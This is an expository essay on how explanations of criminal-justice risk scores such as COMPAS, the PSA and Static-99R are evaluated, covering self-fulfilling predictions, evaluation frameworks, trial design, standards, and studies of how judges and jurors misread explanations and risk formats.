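Some critics think explanations may do harm even when they are accurate. The 2026 article *The interpreter's trap*, which its author summarises in *Escaping the “Interpreter's Trap”*, argues that explanations let officials present an uncertain score as a justification. A judge who follows a high score can point to a scientific tool if the decision turns out badly, while a judge who releases the defendant has to defend that choice alone. An explanation such as "prior arrests" makes following the score even safer for the judge, because it gives them a respectable reason to put in the record without making the prediction any more certain.

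The article is a conceptual case study of COMPAS, so it does not count how many judges behave this way or compare judges who saw explanations with judges who didn't. The incentive it describes is believable, but a judge might also use an explanation to justify departing from a score, for example by noting that most of the points come from one old charge. Its author wants to keep explanations, and recommends interpretable models together with an effective right to contest the output.

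Experiments could show which effect is larger. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a post on a statistics blog, proposes a suitable standard for them: anyone who offers a new explanation method should name a decision it is meant to improve and show that people make that decision better with the explanation than without it.

### Scores that help cause what they predict

Suppose a court gives a young man a long sentence because of a high risk score. A cellmate extorts money from him, and he joins a gang for protection. Soon after his release, he kills someone during a robbery for the gang. The prediction has come true, but he might never have joined the gang if the judge had put him on probation. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2024), in *Making a Murderer*, use a story like this to argue that risk tools may produce some of the crime they predict.

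They argue that risk scores sometimes lead judges to impose harsher sentences, and that imprisonment sometimes makes people more likely to reoffend. They cite research for both claims, including studies of short periods of pretrial detention, but they do not identify a real case in which a score led to a harsher sentence and that sentence led to reoffending. They describe a possible mechanism but do not estimate how common it is.

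If they are right, an account of the formula leaves out something important, and so does an ordinary validation study. One of their examples is a tool that uses blue hair as a predictor. Suppose that 60% of people reoffend after prison and 30% after probation, whatever their hair colour, but that judges imprison 80% of people with blue hair and 20% of everyone else. (The percentages are invented.) The overall reoffending rates are then:

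$$\text{blue hair: } 0.8\times 60\%+0.2\times 30\%=54\%$$

$$\text{others: } 0.2\times 60\%+0.8\times 30\%=36\%$$

A tool that gives points for blue hair will have a readable formula, and it will pass its validation because people with blue hair do reoffend more. Only a comparison among people given the same type of sentence will show that blue hair makes no difference to reoffending.

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen therefore ask for "explainability-in-context", an account of how a tool interacts with the courts and prisons around it. A judge would get at least two predictions for each defendant, one for prison and one for an alternative such as probation. If the two differ a lot, the sentence affects the risk. They know of no existing tool that does this. Such a tool would be hard to build, because judges usually send different kinds of people to prison and to probation, and a simple comparison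 would confuse those differences with the effect of the sentence.

The effect can also run the other way. If a high score leads to close supervision and the supervision works, fewer high scorers will fail and the tool will look less accurate than it was. Severson and colleagues accounted for supervision in their regressions, which helps, but the observed rate a judge sees at each score still reflects the conditions that courts imposed.

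The same argument casts doubt on the ruling in Loomis's case. His judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that this leaves open what the judge would have done if the scores had been low. A score that confirms a judge's view may seem to have no influence, even though a contradictory score might have changed the sentence.

### Tools that no explanation would justify

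Some critics would object to risk scores even if the results were good. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen mention theories of punishment on which a sentence should depend only on what the offender deserves for the crime. Anyone who holds such a theory must reject risk scores at sentencing, however accurate or readable, because the scores concern crimes the person has not committed. The objection has less force before trial, when the court is not supposed to be punishing anyone.

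Babic and colleagues give the related example of a hospital that predicts when patients will die. Even if the hospital could explain the prediction perfectly, it would still have to decide whether to tell patients. The AI Act's ban on crime prediction based solely on profiling or personality traits likewise has no exception for systems that explain their predictions well.

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen do not support a moratorium on risk tools. Judges also make informal predictions, which can be self-fulfilling in the same way and are much harder to study. This is a fair reply to people who object to risk tools because of their effects, provided somebody does study the tools. It does not address the objection to sentencing anyone for future crimes, because that objection also applies to judges' informal predictions.

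### What the results leave out

Defenders of explanations reply that group statistics cannot reveal a wrong entry in one person's record. Suppose 1,000 people score 5, but ten of them should have scored 3 because staff wrongly recorded a pending charge. If 35% of the people correctly scored 5 and 25% of those who should have scored 3 have a new arrest, the mistake lowers the observed rate at score 5 from 35% to 34.9%. No validation study would detect that difference, yet each of the ten may face stricter release conditions. An auditor who checked a random sample of forms could estimate how common such mistakes are, but would miss most of the ten. Their own lawyers could find the mistakes if the report listed the factors behind each score.

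The outcomes may also be biased. A validation study usually counts arrests, and an arrest depends on what the police do as well as on what the defendant does. Suppose 30% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new offence, and police arrest half of them in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. The rearrest rates will be 15% and 7.5%, so a tool that rates people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky will look well calibrated. *The interpreter's trap* calls this kind of evidence "contaminated objectivity". The PSA does not ask where people live, but earlier policing affects its counts of past convictions in much the same way.

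A readable formula shows which inputs might carry the bias into the score, but not how large the bias is. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing outcomes that depend less on the police, such as missed hearings, which courts record themselves. Forecasts of places are harder to check. The Dutch CAS relied mainly on crimes the public had reported, which patrols affect only partly, but a map of drug offences would largely reflect where officers had already looked.

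## How the worth of an explanation is measured

People who hold the four views would use different tests for the same explanation, such as the sheet that lists the nine PSA factors for the 22-year-old defendant. Someone who agrees with Rudin would give a judge the sheet and the points table, and see whether the judge can work out the score of 5. A defender of post-hoc explanations would test faithfulness, for example by changing a factor and rerunning the tool. A lawyer might put a wrong entry on the sheet and see whether the defence notices it and can show that it matters. Critics who judge tools by their results would compare judges' release decisions with and without the sheet.

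Different tests of an explanation can give conflicting results. A judge may add up the points correctly but then set stricter conditions because of a missed court date that the score already counts. A claim that an explanation "works" therefore means little unless the researchers say what they measured.

### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers mostly relied on recognising a good explanation when they saw one. They proposed three levels of testing, which differ in who takes part and how realistic the task is.

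The most realistic level, "application-grounded" evaluation, has real users do their real task. For a risk score, judges would decide actual release hearings with or without an explanation, and researchers would follow what happened to the defendants. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow a shorter or partial version of the task, such as judges deciding on old case files. In both versions, they want the explanations compared with ones written by people, which would show a court whether SHAP values help a judge more than a two-sentence explanation from a pretrial officer does.

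"Human-grounded" evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task. It costs less, and researchers can recruit far more participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three kinds of experiment:

- In a forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. Krishna and colleagues did roughly this with COMPAS data, although their participants were specialists.
- In forward simulation, participants see the explanation and a defendant's facts and predict the tool's output. With the PSA table and the 22-year-old's record, the right answer is 5.
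- In counterfactual simulation, participants also see the output and must say what would change it. "Aged 23" would be a correct way to get from 5 to 4.

The correct answer in a simulation task is the score the tool would give, even if the tool is wrong about the defendant. If the tool gives a 5, someone who predicts a 5 is correct, whether or not the defendant later attends every hearing.

"Functionally-grounded" evaluation uses a property that researchers can calculate, such as the number of lines in a points table, as a stand-in for quality, and it involves no people. RiskSLIM's penalty on each extra line is one such stand-in, and so are most tests of faithfulness. Doshi-Velez and Kim think these measures are most appropriate after tests with people have shown that the type of model is understandable. A three-line table is shorter than the PSA's, but a court cannot tell from the line count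 alone whether judges would use it any better.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) hoped that simple tests of explanations would eventually predict the results of experiments in real settings. To find out which tests do, they imagined a large grid with real tasks down the side, explanation methods along the top, and measured performance in each cell. Filling a cell takes one of those experiments. Few researchers have tested explanations on serving judges or police officers, so most of the cells for risk scores would be empty.

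For now, lay people have to stand in for judges, and their simplified task can make results look better or worse than they would be in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that participants in Dressel and Farid's comparison with COMPAS learned immediately whether each prediction was correct. Later studies without this feedback found considerably less accurate predictions. Laboratory participants also see only a few relevant facts, whereas a judge has to pick out the relevant facts from police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner in court. An explanation that highlights those facts might therefore help a judge more than it helps a volunteer who sees little else.

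### What the common measures miss

Researchers at any level that involves people still have to decide what to record. Seven measures come up often:

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported trust | Officials rate how far they trust the tool | Whether the tool deserves the trust |
| Perceived usefulness | Officials rate how much the explanation helped | Whether their decisions got any better |
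| Comprehension | Officials predict the tool's output, or name a change that would alter it | Whether they use this knowledge when they decide |
| Agreement | The share of final decisions that match the tool's output | Whether the official would have decided the same way anyway, and whether the tool was right |
| Switching | Officials decide, see the output and decide again; researchers count moves to the tool's answer | Whether a move corrected a mistake or caused one |
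| Accuracy | The share of decisions that fit what later happened | How the official got there, and which mistakes do more harm |
| Appropriate reliance | How often officials follow the tool when it is right, and separately when it is wrong | Which mistakes do more harm |

Only the last two measures require researchers to know the correct answer for every case. The others are therefore much easier to collect, which probably explains some of their popularity.

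### Trust in a Dutch police website

Two experiments with Dutch citizens show what a trust measure can and cannot establish. The Dutch police run an online tool that assesses complaints from people who think a web shop or seller has defrauded them, and it may advise them not to file a report. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the experiments, which used a mock version of this tool.

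In the first experiment, 717 people received a recommendation with an explanation of how the system worked, why it made that recommendation, or both. Any explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second experiment, with 1,005 people, added instructions for getting the outcome they wanted. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2021), an earlier summary, describes the effect of those instructions as limited but real.

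According to the same summary, every participant saw the same recommendation. That is a sensible way to isolate the effect of an explanation on trust, but the experiments could not show whether explanations help people distinguish good recommendations from bad ones, because participants saw no bad ones. The 2025 article suggests that people may respond to the government's visible effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. If so, a vague or even mistaken explanation might raise trust almost as much as an accurate one.

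ALGOPOL's *Increasing trust in the police* (2021) reports that 72% of the people whom the live tool had advised not to file a report filed one anyway. In the experiment, 9.4% of participants who were given a specific reason for that advice did so. The figures are not directly comparable, since many of the live tool's users had presumably lost money and the participants had not.

Even a fair comparison would not show whether the drop was beneficial. One reason the live tool could display, written by the researcher, was that the police system listed the web shop as trustworthy. This explanation saves everyone time if the listing is correct, but if the shop has recently started cheating its customers, it leads a victim not to report a crime, even though trust would rise in both cases.

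Results from studies of citizens may not apply to officials. *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with Dutch police officers, found no effect of explanations on trust.

### Two explanations, worked through

The difference between more reliance and better reliance is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a tool gives a yes-or-no answer in 100 cases and is right in 70. An official sees the answer without an explanation and follows it in 49 of the 70 cases where it is right and 21 of the 30 where it is wrong. Departing from a wrong yes-or-no answer gives the right one, so the official is correct in 49 + 9 = 58 cases. Now give the official one of two explanations:

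| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the tool when it is right | 49 of 70 (70%) | 63 of 70 (90%) | 60 of 70 (86%) |
| Follows the tool when it is wrong | 21 of 30 (70%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Agrees with the tool overall | 70 | 90 | 72 |
| Correct decisions | 58 | 66 | 78 |

With B, the official follows the tool in 11 more cases where it is right and in 9 fewer where it is wrong. These changes nearly cancel out in the total, so if a study measured only agreement with the tool, A would look clearly better and B would seem to do almost nothing. Counting net movement towards the tool's answer would have the same problem, giving 20 for A and 2 for B.

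Accuracy puts the explanations in the right order, but A's eight extra correct decisions could still mislead. With A, the official follows the tool more often without getting any better at telling when it is wrong. If an official follows the tool at the same rate $r$ whether it is right or wrong, the number of correct decisions is

$$70r+30(1-r)=30+40r.$$

The number of correct decisions rises from 58 to 66 as $r$ goes from 0.7 to 0.9, and reaches 70 for an official who follows the tool blindly. Any message that increases deference will therefore improve accuracy, as long as the tool is right more than half the time. Even printing the score in a larger font might have this effect. If the tool were right in only 40 cases, the same increase in deference would reduce the number of correct decisions from 46 to 42.

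B's advantage comes from its effect on overrides. The number of cases the official gets right equals the tool's 70, plus the overrides that corrected a mistake, minus the overrides that caused one. Without an explanation, the official overrides the tool 30 times and is right in 9 of them, which gives 70 + 9 − 21 = 58. With A, the official overrides it 10 times and is right in 3. With B, the official overrides it 28 times and is right in 18, and so ends up 8 cases better than the tool. An official can only beat a tool by making more good overrides than bad ones, so a court that wants to know whether its judges add anything to the score could start by comparing the two counts.

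Differences of this size are hard to detect. If decisions are independent, a study needs nearly 600 per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 58% to 66%. Decisions by the same official tend to resemble each other, so a real study would need more.

### A formula for an explanation's value

Accuracy also weights every mistake equally. A court may think that detaining someone needlessly is worse than releasing someone who then misses a hearing, or the reverse. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) offers a way to include such judgements. It treats an explanation as information and measures its value by how much it improves a specified decision.

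To specify the decision, researchers list the possible actions $a$ (release or detain), the possible states of the world $s$ (the defendant would appear or would not), and a payoff $u(a,s)$ for each combination. They also need data on how often each state occurs alongside each piece of information. They can then calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do with some information $V$:

$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

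The ideal decision-maker uses whatever they learn about a case to work out the chance of each state, then takes the action with the highest expected payoff. No real person with the same information can do better on average. $R_\varnothing$ is the ideal decision-maker's average payoff when they know only how common each state is, and so take the same action every time. $R_X$ is their average payoff when they also know all the facts $X$ about each case.

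The value of an explanation to real people is simpler. It is the average payoff $B$ that they achieve with the explanation, minus the average $B_{\neg E}$ that similar people achieve with everything except the explanation:

$$\Delta_{\text{behavioural}}=B-B_{\neg E}$$

Guo and colleagues then compare this gain with the gain that was available. In the example of the invented official, a correct decision scores 1 and a mistake scores 0. We also assume that "no" is the true answer in 60 of the 100 cases, and that perfect use of the case files would get 85 right.

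| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $R_\varnothing$ | Answering "no" every time | 0.60 |
| $R_X$ | Perfect use of all the facts | 0.85 |
| $B_{\neg E}$ | The official without an explanation | 0.58 |
| $B$ with explanation A | The official with A | 0.66 |
| $B$ with explanation B | The official with B | 0.78 |

A is worth 0.08 and B is worth 0.20. The difference $R_X-R_\varnothing$, which Guo and colleagues call the theoretic value of explanation, is 0.25. It is the most that attention to the individual case can add, and researchers can estimate it before recruiting participants. If it is tiny for a task, they should choose another, because no explanation could help much.

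The invented official's score of 0.58 is worse than answering "no" every time. Just telling the official that 60 of 100 such cases end in "no" might therefore produce some of the gain from either explanation. Guo and colleagues consider a gain larger than $R_X-R_\varnothing$ a sign of a badly designed task, since people who gain that much from an explanation must have started below the baseline.

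A further benchmark, $R_{A^H}$, accounts for what officials already know. It is the payoff for an ideal decision-maker who sees only the decisions officials make without the explanation. Here it is 0.60, because the best response to an official who is right in 58 cases is to ignore them and answer "no". The room left for an explanation to improve decisions, $R_X-R_{A^H}$, is still 0.25. If the official had been right in 75 cases, $R_{A^H}$ would have been 0.75 and the room only 0.10. An explanation that helps experienced judges little might therefore have helped beginners more, simply because the judges had less to gain.

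Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal decision-maker who has the facts and the output gains nothing from an explanation that a computer derives from them, because the explanation contains no new information. Anyone who offers such an explanation is therefore assuming that real people fail to extract everything from the facts, which is very likely true.

The proof assumes that the reader already has the facts. A judge who receives only a score of 5 does not know which facts the tool used. From the line "pending charge: yes" in an explanation, the judge may learn of the charge or notice that staff entered it incorrectly. An experiment in which everyone sees the full record cannot detect this benefit.

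### A random explanation that helped

Guo and colleagues applied their benchmarks to two earlier experiments. In one, people used a model to help them judge whether hotel reviews were fake. Heatmaps that highlighted the words the model relied on raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and similar example reviews raised it by 8. Heatmaps that highlighted *random* words raised it by 7, with a margin of error from 3 to 10.

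So most of the apparent benefit of the real heatmaps may have had nothing to do with their content. Perhaps any heatmap made the model look more authoritative, and people who were poor at spotting fake reviews did better by deferring to the model, as with explanation A. The comparison doesn't prove this, but it suggests that studies of risk scores should compare real explanations with a dummy explanation as well as with none, as drug trials use a placebo.

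In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. None of the four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by more than about two points, and on beer reviews several lowered it slightly. The explanations contained almost no information beyond what the participants' own answers already reflected, so the benchmarks would have shown beforehand that the explanations would fail to help.

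The wider evidence is similarly disappointing. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 measured effects from experiments on decisions made with AI help, some of which included explanations. On average, the explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. Guo and colleagues also argue that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to help people. The random heatmaps support the claim that it isn't necessary. A court still has reason to insist on faithfulness, because a defendant may rely on the explanation to challenge the score.

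The framework has little to offer on whether a defendant had a fair chance to answer, because it requires a true state of the world, such as whether the defendant would have appeared in court. Researchers could add a payoff for each error that a defendant corrects, but that would not easily capture the idea that people deserve an explanation even of a correct score. The choice of payoffs is also political. Where people disagree about them, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis over a wide range of payoffs to see whether one explanation performs best under all of them.

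### When nobody can know the right answer

All of these calculations require knowing whether each decision was correct. In a pretrial court, researchers can find that out only for the defendants whom judges released. A detained defendant has no chance to miss a hearing, so nobody learns whether the detention was necessary. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose judges who see no explanation release 70 of 100 defendants, of whom 50 appear in court and 20 do not. The other 30 stay in jail, so no record can show whether they would have appeared. The judges made 80 correct decisions if none of the 30 would have appeared, 50 if all of them would have, and somewhere in between if only some would have.

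A randomised trial gets around part of the problem. Let judges with an explanation release 75 of another 100 defendants, of whom 55 appear and 20 do not. If chance alone decided which defendants' judges saw the explanation, roughly the same number in each group would have failed to appear if released. That number is unknown, but it cancels out when researchers subtract one group from the other. The change in correct decisions is the change in released defendants who appeared, minus the change in released defendants who did not, or 5 − 0 = 5. (This treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and sampling error would swamp a difference of 5 in groups this small.)

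The trial measures how much an explanation improves decisions, but not how good those decisions are overall. It also cannot be used to calculate the two percentages in the table for explanations A and B, because nobody knows how many of the tool's warnings about detained defendants were right.

Without a trial, researchers have to make stronger assumptions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe two approaches:

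- Stevenson and Doleac, who studied a sentencing tool in Virginia, assumed that people in custody would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. This fails if judges lock people up for reasons that the data do not record, such as a gang tattoo.
- Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that courts assigned cases at random to judges of differing leniency. A lenient judge's released defendants show what would have happened to similar people whom a strict judge detained. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detain, the researchers could only try out different assumptions.

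Seminar-room experiments with old case files include only defendants whom a judge had released, because their outcomes are known. This excludes the defendants who worried the original judges most, and an explanation might matter more in those cases.

A known outcome does not always show whether the decision was right. A sentencing judge considers punishment and deterrence as well as risk, so a judge who imprisons a low-risk offender may still have read the score correctly. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail decisions partly because the law required judges in those cases to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. Police forecasts raise a related problem, because if a patrol prevents a predicted burglary, the correct forecast looks like a false alarm.

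### When the experiment changes the judge

Random assignment is therefore very valuable in courts, but the usual analysis assumes that seeing the score in one case does not affect the judge's decision in another. Raji and Liu (2025) doubt this in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, one judge saw the PSA score in even-numbered cases and not in odd-numbered ones. People like to be consistent, so a judge who gets a score only half the time may stick to the old routine and ignore it.

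In one model, a judge's responsiveness is the chance that the judge follows the recommendation when it differs from what the judge would otherwise have done. In the simplest version, responsiveness is $b+az$, where $z$ is the share of past cases in which the judge saw a score. The effect of the score on decisions is responsiveness multiplied by $\rho$, the average gap between the recommended decision and the judge's own.

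Suppose $b=0.3$, $a=0.4$ and $\rho=0.2$ (invented values). If two judges each see scores in half their cases, their responsiveness is 0.5 and the trial measures an effect of 0.10. If one judge always sees scores and the other never does, the first judge's responsiveness is 0.7 and the trial measures an effect of 0.14, even though the cases and scores are the same. In general, the two measured effects differ by $a\rho/2$, and the design with alternating cases underestimates the effect the tool would have if the court adopted it for every case.

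The bias can also go the other way. Judges may be able to act on only so many warnings, and may pay less attention as they see more of them. A judge who gets scores in only half the cases sees fewer warnings, so a trial with alternating cases would exaggerate the effect of full adoption. The same could happen if judges lose trust as they notice the tool's mistakes, which requires them to find out what happened to earlier defendants.

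Raji and Liu ran simulations on the Dane County data with several simulated judges. Changing only how many scores each judge saw could alter the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, while the effect for white men hardly changed. Because the judges' behavior was built into the simulation, the results show how large the bias could be, but not that the real judge behaved this way. The trial's researchers had tested whether one case affected another and found no statistically significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test shuffled the order of cases but kept the share of cases with scores the same, so it could not have detected a response to that share.

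This problem seems to affect explanations even more than scores. A judge who reads in one case that the PSA ignores employment will still know it in the next case, even if no explanation is given there. The comparison cases then benefit from the explanation too, and the trial underestimates its value.

The obvious remedy is to assign judges instead of cases, so that each judge either always or never gets explanations. Raji and Liu's calculation assumes two identical judges, but real judges differ. With one judge in each group, a difference in decisions might only mean that one of them is stricter. A convincing trial would need many judges, and a single county may not have enough.

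### What NIST and ISO ask for

An agency that wants to avoid all this might look for an official standard to meet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in a report by NIST (2021), proposed four principles for explainable AI:

- The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs and processes ("explanation").
- The individual user can understand them ("meaningful").
- They correctly reflect how the system produced the output ("explanation accuracy").
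- The system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is sufficiently confident ("knowledge limits").

"Meaningful" corresponds to comprehension and "explanation accuracy" to faithfulness. The fourth principle concerns the tool more than the explanation, and applying it would have raised questions about Oxrec's use of Swedish data in the Netherlands. NIST sets no numerical threshold for any of the four, such as how many users must understand an explanation or how much confidence is enough. The principles also don't require explanations to improve decisions, so explanation A could satisfy all of them.

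In NIST's draft, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020) wrote that different users need different types of explanation, so a fixed pass mark would have been difficult to write. They also assessed how well people's explanations meet the four principles, which helps guard against demanding more from software than from a probation officer.

In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (TS 6254), which describes methods for meeting the aims of different groups, including policy makers and end users. According to the fuller summary from BSI, the British standards body, it also covers which methods suit which aims at each stage of a system's life. By that description, it is a guide to choosing a method and doesn't set a pass-or-fail test for explanations.

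A court or police force that wants a pass mark will have to set its own. It could require officials who have the explanation to make more correct decisions than they would by simply following the score. Under this rule, A would fail at 66 and B would pass at 78. But a trial in a working court could not apply the rule, because when a judge detains someone who would have been released based on the score, nobody finds out whether release would have been correct. The court would have to test its judges on old cases with known outcomes, and accept that those cases leave out the riskiest defendants.

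## Whether judges and police staff understand what they are shown

Comprehension is easier to measure than decision quality, but hardly anyone has measured it in serving judges. The main exception is a 2022 study in which Yacoby and colleagues gave eight American state judges counterfactual explanations of PSA recommendations. Nobody seems to have repeated it with other judges.

### Eight judges thinking aloud

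Four of the judges worked in a Mountain state and four in a Southwestern one. They had been judges for 3 to 26.5 years, with an average of 16.4. Their districts all used the PSA, so only the counterfactuals were new to them.

The researchers built their cases from the charges and risk factors of real defendants in an Iowa county, and invented the names, birth dates and races. Each case came with one of six recommended release options, lettered from A, the least restrictive, to F. A computer found the counterfactuals by going through every combination of the PSA's nine factors and keeping those that differed from the defendant's in one respect and led to a different recommendation. The judge saw them in two red boxes, one for changes that would make the recommendation less restrictive and one for changes that would make it more so. For the 22-year-old in the earlier example, the first box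 might include "aged 23 or older".

After a short tutorial and some comprehension questions, each judge worked through cases on a video call. For each case, the judge read the facts and the recommendation, talked through their reasoning, and chose release conditions. The researchers then showed the counterfactuals and asked whether the judge wanted to change the decision. Sessions lasted about an hour. Judges completed 4.4 cases each on average, or about 35 in total.

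All eight mistook the hypothetical changes for real information about the defendant. One judge read a counterfactual with one missed court date instead of two, and asked whether that was now the defendant's record. The same judge saw a hypothetical pending charge and asked what the charge was. That would be a sensible question about a real person, but it had no answer here because the PSA adds the same points for any pending charge. The two boxes added to the confusion, since a defendant cannot have both a shorter and a longer record. Several judges asked which box was true, and one declared an impasse.

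Judges revised their decisions to match the changes while they believed the changes were real. When the interviewer explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, they returned to their original decisions and stopped considering the counterfactuals. One judge asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" Another said they would now be even more convinced that they had been right, although the counterfactuals contained no evidence about whether the decision was right.

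### More training made little difference

In the first round, Yacoby and colleagues did not tell the judges how to use a counterfactual, because they did not want to steer them. After four judges in a row misread the boxes, the researchers added a live presentation for the other four that explained what a counterfactual is and gave concrete uses. For example, if the recommendation depends on whether a defendant is 22 or 23, a judge who thinks age matters little can adjust for that. The researchers then asked these judges to explain counterfactuals back to them, and nearly all did it well.

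The judges still misread the counterfactuals when they reached the cases, and ignored them once corrected. They would have passed a comprehension quiz and then mistaken a hypothetical conviction for a real one. Tests of understanding should therefore take place during a decision, when the judge is thinking about the defendant and not about the software.

A judge who made this mistake in court, and detained someone because of a conviction that existed only in the explanation, would probably violate the defendant's right to due process, as the researchers point out. In the study, an interviewer was there to correct the judge. In court there may be no such person, and there is much less time. The judges in the study had nearly 14 minutes per case, though that includes the tutorial and the talking. An American pretrial hearing lasts two to five minutes, according to Esthappan (2025) in *Assessing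 the Risks of Risk Assessments*.

### Whether legal training is to blame

Yacoby and colleagues suspect that the judges struggled because of their legal training, not a lack of statistical knowledge. Law students learn to ask whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had acted more reasonably, changing that one action and keeping everything else the same. The counterfactuals instead changed the defendant's past to reveal something about the tool. A defendant can't change the number of prior convictions by the time of the hearing, so a judge has no legal reason to imagine a different number.

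This fits what the judges said, but one of the researchers' own examples suggests otherwise. In an employment discrimination case, a court may ask whether a manager would have made the same decision if the employee's race or gender had been different. The court imagines changing a fact about the employee to learn how the manager decides, and a counterfactual about the PSA uses the same method to show how the tool works. Judges might recognise this reasoning if the explanation presented the tool as the decision-maker: "For an otherwise identical defendant aged 23, the PSA would have recommended B instead of C." No one has reported showing judges a version like that.

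The survey may also have contributed, because it's natural for judges to assume that the facts have changed when they see a page of altered facts and are then asked whether they want to change their decision.

The fourth judge in the first round did see a use for the counterfactuals. If one small change moved the recommendation from monthly phone calls to electronic monitoring, this judge would wonder about the "underlying math" and ask somebody to explain it, as the researchers had hoped. But the judge also said that such a jump would make them worry that the original recommendation was not restrictive enough. An explanation meant to make judges more cautious about the tool could therefore make them stricter with the defendant.

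The judge's other idea was more promising. Suppose a defendant missed a court date more than two years ago and has since gone through treatment and settled down. A judge who knows that the recommendation depends on that missed date could reasonably discount it. The judge imagined doing this in a hearing, where the lawyers can supply the background, rather than in a decision made on paper.

### How far eight judges can take the argument

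If only half of all judges made this mistake, the chance that eight randomly chosen ones would all make it would be 1 in 256. So the small sample is less of a problem than it seems, at least for the misreading. But the judges were not a random sample, since the researchers approached some directly and found others through personal contacts. All eight saw the same red boxes, so the study is good evidence that this presentation fails with judges, but not that every presentation would.

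The study also had no comparison group. To test the theory about legal training, researchers would have to show the same boxes to people who never studied law. To learn whether counterfactuals are worse than other explanations, they would have to give some judges another kind, such as the points table. Every judge had announced a decision before seeing the counterfactuals and may have wanted to stick to it. Judges might have paid more attention to the explanation if they had seen it together with the facts, but it might also have misled them more easily.

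Ignoring the counterfactuals may even have been reasonable. They show how sensitive the PSA is to each fact, which matters only to a judge who relies on the PSA.

### What the judges did with the PSA itself

In the first half of each case, before the counterfactuals appeared, most of the judges looked first at the charge and the facts about the defendant, and only glanced at the PSA scores. One judge said that they never really looked at the recommendations in court and considered the PSA invalid for domestic violence cases.

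The judges' accounts of their own habits weren't always consistent. One judge who claimed to rely mostly on the facts also described accepting the tool's result at either end of the scale and examining the individual factors only for a 3, 4 or 5. Another preferred the facts but, for consistency, followed the recommendation when it was close to their own view. A third said that the people running a pilot programme, who wanted to assess the recommendations, had asked judges to follow them. The PSA's developer and New Jersey's courts have said that judges don't have to follow the tool. If a court has in practice asked a judge to defer, even a very good explanation will have little effect on that judge's decisions.

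One judge in a district that used the PSA misunderstood the score itself. A defendant aged 20 or younger, with no record, had scored 2 for "new criminal activity", and the judge objected that there was only one charge. The judge seems to have thought that the score counted the current charge, but it estimates the risk of a future arrest. Under the public points table, age alone gives such a defendant a score of 2.

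The judge needed only a line beside the score saying "2 points for age, 0 for everything else." The judge might then have disagreed that young people should get the extra points, but would at least have been disagreeing with what the tool really does.

### "High", "three times as likely" and "31%"

Many officials are shown a score without an explanation, with only some words or numbers to help them interpret it. Those words and numbers affect how dangerous a person seems, as Jorge Varela and colleagues showed in a 2014 experiment summarised in Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk*. They used the Static-99R, a ten-item tool that estimates the risk that a man convicted of a sexual offence will commit another.

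The participants were 211 people who had reported for jury duty. They read a two-page document about an offender called Mr. Donaldson, whose score was either 1 or 6. The document gave the meaning of the score in one of three formats:

| Format | Score of 1 | Score of 6 | Did readers rate the two scores differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Low risk | High risk | Yes, clearly |
| Comparison with the typical sex offender | Three-fourths the reoffending rate | 2.91 times the rate | Only slightly, and not significantly |
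| Share rearrested for a sexual offence within five years | 9.4% | 31.2% | Hardly at all |

In the last row, the second figure is more than three times the first, yet readers saw the two men as about equally dangerous. Their earlier beliefs probably outweighed the numbers. Across all the formats, 95% of participants said that Mr. Donaldson would commit a new sexual offence within five years, including people who had just read that 9.4% of men like him were rearrested for one. Rearrest figures miss some offences, but hardly enough to explain that gap.

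The comparison format produced the plainest misreading. Among people who read that Mr. Donaldson's rate was three-fourths that of the typical offender, almost 80% said he was *more* likely than other offenders to reoffend. They may have had trouble with the fraction, or they may have thought he was dangerous regardless of the report. Participants shown the low score were also more likely to call the result difficult to understand and unimportant. Since the sentences were nearly identical apart from the numbers, "difficult to understand" may partly have meant "difficult to believe". That would be confirmation bias, which would mostly harm defendants rated low risk.

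The readers' response to categories is not enough reason for courts to use them, because a reader can respond strongly to a label and still misjudge the risk. More than two-thirds of the men in the "high" category were not rearrested for a sexual offence in five years, and the label made people who already overestimated the danger rate it higher still. The label "high risk" can also imply to a judge that something must be done, whereas a judge shown "31%" has to decide whether that is a lot.

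Percentages have a different weakness, because they depend on which comparison group someone chooses. The figures of 9.4% and 31.2% come from the highest-risk research sample. With the routine sample, which is appropriate for most evaluations according to the tool's workbook, the same scores of 1 and 6 correspond to 3.8% and 14.7%. An expert witness can more than halve the risk reported for a score of 6 by choosing the routine sample. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, surveyed 109 experts who do these evaluations. Most gave courts at least one reoffending rate, but they agreed on little else, and how they reported scores differed according to the side they usually worked for.

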